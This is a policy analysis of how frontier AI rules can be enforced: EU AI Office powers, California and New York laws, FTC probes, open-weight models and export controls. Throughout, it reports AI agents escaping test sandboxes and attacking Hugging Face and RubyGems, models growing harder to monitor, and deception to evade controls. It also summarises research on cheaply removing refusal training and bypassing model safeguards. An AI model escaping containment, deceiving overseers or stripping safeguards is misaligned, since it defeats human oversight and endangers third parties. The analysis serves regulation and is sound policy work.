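| Legal authority | Weak: no statute requires a test, and export controls cover only foreign access | Strong for released models; disputed in the EU for unreleased ones | Indirect, through consumer law |
| Information | Good while developers cooperate, because officials can try the model | Formal requests in the EU; mostly developers' own reports in the states | Poor, unless an auditor or investigator gets inside |
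| Skilled staff | CAISI and the NSA can test models themselves | About 40 AI safety staff in Brussels | Consumer agencies have investigators but were not set up to test models |
| Penalties | None for declining a test, but export controls can take a product off the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU; up to $1 million or $3 million per violation in California and New York | Usually no federal fine for a first deceptive promise |
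| Reach over foreign firms | Little over a developer that does not need American goodwill | Any company that puts a model on the market there | Only companies that sign |
| Political will | Strong since June, but hard to predict | Growing in Brussels, under pressure from Washington | Changes with the administration |

### What the AI Office can do

For the first year of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the European Commission could only ask developers to comply. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to make them, and it acts through the AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate:

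1. **Information.** The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and safety reports.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, or the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, the office can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through an API and ask for source code.
3. **Corrective measures.** The office can tell a company to comply or to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.
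4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers faces the same maximum penalty as one that breaks one of the Act's main duties. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, therefore advises its clients to set up accuracy checks before they receive a request.

The percentage overtakes the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so its ceiling would be:

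0.03 × $403 billion ≈ $12.1 billion

An actual fine would probably be much smaller than the maximum. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. The Commission opened proceedings against X under that law in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later.

Companies also have rights that slow the process. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces a regulation, in force since 10 August, that lets them see the European Commission's file and respond to its preliminary findings. They can also challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient.

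### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, writes that the request was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that more than 30 developers received one. Those with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their top-tier duties.

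The questions covered how developers protect their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The office separately pressed developers that had not published summaries of their training data. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

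The Commission took a sharper tone in September, when a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient.

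By late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

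This is a quick start for a new regulator, but so far it has only asked questions. The Commission has not announced a compulsory evaluation or a fine under these powers. Four months is too short to call that a failure, especially for a small office.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. Even on the higher figure, the office has little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August, and those specialists may have to judge evidence from companies that employ thousands of people.

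The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, told Soares that the office should focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That is sensible, although it would leave smaller developers largely unsupervised.

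Outsiders can fill some of the gaps. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, and the office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office already has the right to inspect models, but the EU is still expanding its capacity to evaluate them, especially for hacking ability. Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* that this project should be operational by 2027.

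Politics may limit enforcement more than staffing does. The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most of the leading companies are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price". If the Commission fines OpenAI, it should expect a similar reaction, possibly including tariffs.

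### Does the Act reach unreleased models?

The summer's incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the Act exempts work before release. Article 2(6) also excludes AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Lawyers quickly questioned whether the Commission could investigate the incidents.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made public a dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents that begin in testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face,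 which has European customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a law, but a weak argument that the EU already has one. The Act mostly refers to models that have been placed on the market, and a model can affect the market without being placed on it.

The Commission has a better argument in the duty to manage systemic risks, which it says applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main pre-training run. If a company later sells a model, careless containment during its development could breach that duty. That argument fits the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released a month later. It fits the Hugging Face attack less well because, according to Andrš, OpenAI's technical report gave the broadest confirmed role in that attack to a research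 model meant only for internal use. If OpenAI never releases that model, it may never enter the European market.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes another way the Act could apply to AI systems used only inside a company. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The Act covers companies "putting into service" an AI system, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its European staff a powerful internal assistant could therefore be covered even if it has no customers.

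This argument has limits. The phrase applies to AI systems, whereas the Act refers to general-purpose models being placed on the market. A laboratory whose only users are in San Francisco might also fall outside it. Pistillo tries to reconcile the provisions by treating internal use as covered unless the system exists solely for scientific research, and tests before internal use as exempt. On this reading, a model's escape during a test might be covered if staff were already using the model for ordinary work, but not if it happened a week before they started.

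The Commission seems to have already committed itself to a broad reading of the Act. Soares reports that it admitted OpenAI had failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. It would be odd to require a report on an event the Act does not cover. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) also argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be.

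Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest power will be of little use in such cases, because it can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the offending model and moved on to another. He suggested that the Commission might require a company to cut off its models' internet access until it fixes the safety problems. That would address the danger much more directly than a recall, but it would also involve the Commission most deeply in the company's internal work, where its authority is most uncertain. A court will probably have to decide how far that authority extends, unless legislators amend the Act.

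### American state laws

California avoided much of this argument because SB 53, as Pistillo notes, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. But its penalties are far smaller than Europe's. Only the California attorney general can seek them, up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Alphabet took in $1 million of revenue about every 78 seconds in 2025. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for the law's main duties, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue.

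New York's RAISE Act allows its attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. New York cannot enforce the law until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois should get better evidence than the other two states because SB 315 requires outside evaluations.

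These laws have some use despite their small fines. A finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would worry its customers and investors, and could help people suing it for other reasons. But a company deciding whether to delay a model worth billions of dollars will give little thought to a $1 million fine.

The Midas Project made an early complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows a weakness in making companies follow their own documents, because the company that writes a rule is also the best witness to what it meant.

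SB 53's reporting duty is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack on Hugging Face that injured nobody may well not qualify. California's November lawsuit over that attack relied on older, general laws rather than SB 53.

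### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can stop states from enforcing their own AI laws by overriding (pre-empting) those laws, but its attempts have failed so far. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI rules as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters also tried and failed to put a similar ban in that year's defence bill.

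In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their federal broadband money at risk. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or violates the Constitution.

Neither argument looks easy to make against SB 53. No federal statute on frontier models exists for it to conflict with. If the government argued that California is unlawfully burdening trade between the states, it would have to contend with a 2023 Supreme Court decision that upheld a Californian law on pork, even though the law mostly affected farmers in other states. A developer might have more success with a free-speech claim against compulsory disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a Californian law that made social media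 companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. Reports about safety tests are more factual and less political than those reports, which should help the state.

The larger threat is a deal in Congress that gives the federal government some power over frontier models and takes that power away from the states, as the Senate draft discussed in September would have done. Whether this would strengthen enforcement depends on what replaces the state laws, since a federal duty with no inspectors to enforce it could be weaker than SB 53.

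### The legal limits on federal approval

Congress could very probably require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The Constitution lets it regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and it has used that power to require approval for drugs and aircraft. A president would have more difficulty doing the same without Congress.

An official who refused to let Americans use a new model would need a much clearer law than the export controls the government used in June. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. In 2022 it held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic and political importance must point to clear authority in a statute. In February 2026 it ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs.

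A statute would solve that problem but leave others. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. A loosely worded definition of "frontier model" would therefore help officials keep up with the technology but give developers more to challenge in court. The Court also ruled that year that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges, because defendants had a right to a jury. An American AI regulator might therefore have to go to court to collect some of its fines, whereas the European Commission can impose a fine first and defend it afterwards.

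Developers would probably also call a licence a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking. Courts have not settled how far this applies to a model or its weights, but the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film censorship is a useful guide to drafting a legally safer law. Maryland's censors lost because the state's system did not guarantee a prompt court decision or require the censor, rather than the film's exhibitor, to go to court. A licensing law with a short deadline, published criteria and a quick appeal would have a much better chance in court than the improvised controls of June 2026, and would be fairer to developers.

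### When a broken promise is deceptive

A company that breaks a voluntary code usually breaks no law. But if it falsely tells the public that it is keeping a promise, that statement may be illegal. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices.

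Since the 1990s, the FTC has taken action against websites that published a privacy policy and ignored it, even though no general federal law required most of them to have one. An AI company that falsely claimed to have tested a model for dangerous abilities would be in much the same position.

Other promises are harder to enforce. A promise to "prioritize research" is too vague to prove false. A company that publicly rewrites its framework before releasing a model has not deceived anyone about the new version. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and someone choosing a chatbot for homework help may not care how the developer protects its weights. SB 53 is stronger here because it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not a consumer relied on them.

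The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it normally seeks an order that controls the company's future conduct, often for 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook, for example, agreed to an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated that order.

The FTC's current inquiry will test how well this works for AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the news reports, the agency confirmed in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. The demands sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety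 incidents* (2026). Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

So far the inquiry shows that an agency can compel evidence about safety without a special AI law. The FTC has not published any findings or shown that either company deceived anyone. Still, its demands could give officials internal records that the researchers who score voluntary commitments have never seen. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and change how it designs its models.

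The FTC's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and his administration has been fighting Anthropic in court over military uses of Claude. The inquiry also covers OpenAI and other companies, so it is less likely to be simply a way to punish Anthropic, but a company placed under an order will probably still argue that it was punitive.

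The FTC can also undo an order when policy changes. In December 2024 the agency finalised an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it set the order aside, citing the administration's AI Action Plan.

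## Open-weight and closed models under each approach

Most enforcement powers work through the company that controls a model. The European Commission can tell that company to restrict or recall the model, and one letter to Anthropic was enough to take Fable 5 off the market. Once a developer has published a model's weights, copies will keep running on other people's machines even if the developer obeys every order. People can also alter those copies, so the model that officials tested may not be the one in use.

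Open release also reduces the information available about misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic had spotted the activity in its records, closed the accounts and warned victims. The case shows that people misuse closed models too, but if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own servers, no AI company would have had records to check.

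### What defenders of openness value

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is mostly about risk, but it also describes the benefits of open weights fairly. Users get privacy, easy adaptation and a model that its developer can't change or retire, and they pay only for computing. Some safety research, including work by the institute's own staff, needs access to the weights. Outsiders can also test an open model for sandbagging by training it further, without needing anyone's permission.

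In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. No government could have cut off their access to a downloaded model that way.

Competition between open-weight and closed models is visible in prices. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) says that open models have particular advantages for non-profits like the institute.

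Using open-weight models to avoid depending on a few American firms may, however, mean depending on Chinese ones. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares this with Huawei's strategy in telecoms. China gives the weights away and sells the products around them.

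### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share them.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption applies only to models released under a free and open-source licence. Meta's Llama licence fails the Commission's test because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. DeepSeek's R1 would probably pass.

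The hypothetical model loses the exemption because it is far above the threshold for systemic risk, so its developer has the same duties as OpenAI. According to the Act's preamble, early notice to the Commission is especially important for open-source models because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The Commission could later fine the developer or have the official download page taken down, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

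Someone who alters the model takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than about a third of the original compute, or roughly 7 × 10^25 operations. Training the model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the person most likely to make the model dangerous has no duties as a developer, although ordinary criminal law still applies.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. A company releasing an open-weight model must publish its safety framework and a report on the model, as it would for a closed one. After release, the company must report serious incidents, but it will often learn of them from the news. The law gives California no power to recall the model.

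**China's filing rules** apply to public services, so putting weights on a hosting site does not by itself trigger the security assessment, though the developer would have to register its own public chatbot. China's 2024 technical standard also required companies that build public services on someone else's model to use a registered one. Officials can therefore shut down an unregistered service hosted in China, but they have no similar control over copies abroad.

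**The US voluntary framework.** Testing under the June 2026 order is voluntary for developers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the resulting framework apparently excludes all open models. The framework's text is secret, so outsiders can't check this. If the report is right, the only federal review of frontier releases doesn't cover open models, whose release nobody can reverse.

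Companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights, but they could still choose to publish weights. Meta had released Llama 2 three days before it signed. A signatory would have to test the hypothetical model and report on it if it was powerful enough to be covered. The White House's summary said companies should consider security risks before releasing weights, but the commitments set no standard for that decision and contain no remedy if it turns out badly.

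### Washington's answers from 2023 to 2026

President Biden's October 2023 order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on open weights and report back. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the work and received more than 300 comments. In one, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla strongly supported openness and warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

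The NTIA's July 2024 report recommended against restricting open weights at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out needing them later. It advised the government to collect and assess evidence, and to prepare to act if the risks grew.

That was reasonable advice for the models of 2024. Part of it has survived the order's revocation, because CAISI now tests leading open models. It published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026) and its own assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. The government still has no published rule for what happens when a result is alarming.

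California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, dealt with altered copies more directly. It would have made copies and lightly modified versions the original developer's responsibility, so developers would have had to consider before release what others might do to their models. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become responsible for the result. Early critics feared that the bill's shutdown requirement would make open release impossible, since developers can't shut down copies held by others. Legislators amended the requirement to cover only copies that the developer controlled. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care that altered versions would not cause a catastrophe, which is hard to guarantee with open weights.

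The Trump administration's 2025 Action Plan encouraged open models. A year later, some officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Nvidia organised an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it days after it came out, but Anthropic did not (Masnick 2026, *open weights*, a collection of Techdirt posts). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so both had commercial reasons for their positions.

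Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have a duty to reduce risk. That position is easier to defend than exempting models because their weights are open, but it leaves open how a developer could meet that duty once the weights are public.

### What do open weights add to the danger?

The relevant measure of an open model's risk is how much it adds to what a wrongdoer could already do with search engines, existing software and other models. Researchers call this marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed studies of open models and found that most had not measured marginal risk well enough to draw conclusions about cyberattacks or biological weapons. They thought open models had already considerably increased the risk from fake sexual images of real people.

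In a 2023 study by MIT researchers, participants posing as attackers questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them retrained to stop refusing requests. The retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain a pandemic virus. But the study had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not show how much the model had helped.

In August 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it against other models. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it was not a neutral judge, but testing the most dangerous version an attacker could make is the right method for open weights.

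The evidence on hacking became more worrying in 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the Chinese model could build complete attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing each, by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

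These tests are fairly strong evidence of added risk, because an attacker can get help from GLM-5.3 that a well-guarded closed model would refuse. They do not document any real victims.

Measuring each model against the previous one can also miss cumulative risk, because ten releases in a row might each add little to what attackers can already do but together add a great deal. The EU's Code of Practice has this flaw, since signatories need not protect the weights of a model weaker than one anyone can download.

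### Can safeguards survive publication?

People who download an open-weight model can usually remove its refusal training. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all the refusals from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Other researchers later designed safeguards to resist such tampering, but when Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested two of them in 2024, small changes to the attack were often enough to defeat them. Filters and account bans don't help either, because they aren't part of the weights that people download.

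Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data works better. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI and UK AISI filtered biological-weapons material from the data before training. Their models resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, far more than models protected by earlier methods had withstood. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The models were also small, and filtering suits biology better than hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

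Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tried something similar for hacking. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. Even so, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Kimi model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks.

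### How far behind are open models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, he counts from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open model.

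Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, which was published in October and is based on GLM-5.3. Epoch AI lists its earlier estimates in *Open-weight models*. The post *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
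| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for the best open model; 177 for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Mixed, on 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public questions; 8 to 10 on private ones |

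The figures differ partly because they cover different abilities and because Epoch AI's October estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The gap between results on public and private questions suggests that general indexes may overstate open models' abilities, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A regulator can reasonably assume that open models trail closed ones by about three to seven months, with the longer end more relevant to hacking. For biology, the only estimate is a rougher one from SaferAI, which put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web.

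### What the lag means for each instrument

Restricting a closed model limits access to its abilities only until an open-weight model matches them. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were public 148 days later. If the government had barred everyone from using Mythos 5, anyone could have downloaded a model with comparable hacking ability within about five months. A ban might also have slowed the developers of open-weight models, if they train on the answers of American models, but nobody knows by how much.

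Not everyone who downloads a model like this can run it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, leaving no room for the computation itself. A criminal gang can rent those chips, but someone with only a laptop has to wait for smaller models that are as capable. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models running on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

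Five months can be valuable to defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that those with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar open models arrived. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until users have the fix, as the Firefox tests illustrate. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) overstates its case, because a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. Such a restriction is less useful against biological threats, since no software update can protect people from a new pathogen.

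A 93-day lead leaves little time for approval. A 30-day review would use up about a third of it, and a six-month review could leave an American company waiting to sell a model while a foreign developer gave away a better one. Refusing to approve American open-weight models would currently achieve even less, because the best of them is about three months behind China's.

Staged release is a more practical check. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October and published the weights 11 days later. CAISI and UK AISI likewise published their assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were due. A law could require an interval like this and let officials object while the developer can still withdraw the model. Eleven days is probably too short for a thorough examination.

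Risk-tiered law has wider reach in principle. The AI Act covers a Chinese developer that offers its weights in Europe, though a fine would be hard to collect from a company with little European business. If a developer's licence excludes Europe, the Commission's guidelines place the duties on the company that builds the model into a product there. The rules are easier to enforce against that company because it has an address and customers, but it may know very little about how the model was trained.

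How well voluntary codes work depends on the least careful developer near the frontier. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which require companies to hold back a model whose severe risks they can't control, and then released GLM-5.3 with safeguards that Anthropic found easy to bypass. Z.ai's own thresholds might have allowed the release, but outsiders can't check because the company hasn't published a full framework.

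The lag also supports the complaint by opponents of special rules that restricting one company's model merely sends users elsewhere. But it weakens their alternative, which is to punish people who cause harm, because investigators will find it harder to trace an attacker who has no account with any provider.

Some defenders of openness accept a narrow power to stop publication. *Responsibility follows control* would allow a release to be blocked only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The test should also cover how soon an equivalent model will be available, because blocking one release prevents little if an equivalent is already out or a few weeks away.

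### Are weights speech?

The free-speech argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department refused permission under its export controls. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, so the decision has no legal force, but other courts adopted its reasoning.

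Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment precedent on source code doesn't extend to weights. Unlike source code, weights are billions of numbers that even an expert can't read and understand, and their main purpose is to make a computer do something. Some would reply that weights are scientific data, which is often just as unreadable. Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use weights to run a model.

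This seems right for most downloads, though less so for downloads by researchers who study the weights themselves. Rozenshtein also allows for exceptions. A restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, and someone might publish weights as a protest.

Critics of SB 1047 also argued that a model's answers are protected speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls this constitutional objection weak, though its writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy. A rule aimed at hacking ability is easier to defend than one aimed at opinions, such as China's political tests, which would fail in an American court.

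Even if weights count as speech, the government can sometimes restrict them. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. The order dealt with what the program did rather than any message it carried. The government must show that such a restriction serves an important purpose without burdening more speech than necessary. Officials would struggle to show this for an American model if anyone could download a Chinese equivalent.

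In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. This is prudent because the protections would place little burden on the government.

### What export controls can reach

American export rules generally do not cover technology that its owner has published for anyone to obtain. A developer can therefore need a licence to give unpublished weights to one engineer abroad, but the rules generally no longer apply once it posts those weights publicly.

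The Biden administration kept the exception for open-weight models in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the first American export control on model weights. The rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

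A new rule could require American developers to get a licence before publishing their models' weights. Just Security objects that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. The controls would also not apply to weights published from Beijing. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, adds that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open models.

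Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one candidate, because training a frontier model takes far more of them than running one. American developers' hosted services are another, because a company can watch for customers who collect answers in bulk to train a rival model. Both controls would have to work before a foreign developer publishes its model's weights.

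After a Chinese model's weights are published, the government might try to stop American cloud companies from hosting it. It could use its separate power over foreign technology used in the United States, under which it banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Lawyers would then argue about whether weights are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the emergency-powers law that this power rests on. A successful ban would affect the many businesses that rent access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but an attacker with a copy of the weights and enough chips could still run the model.
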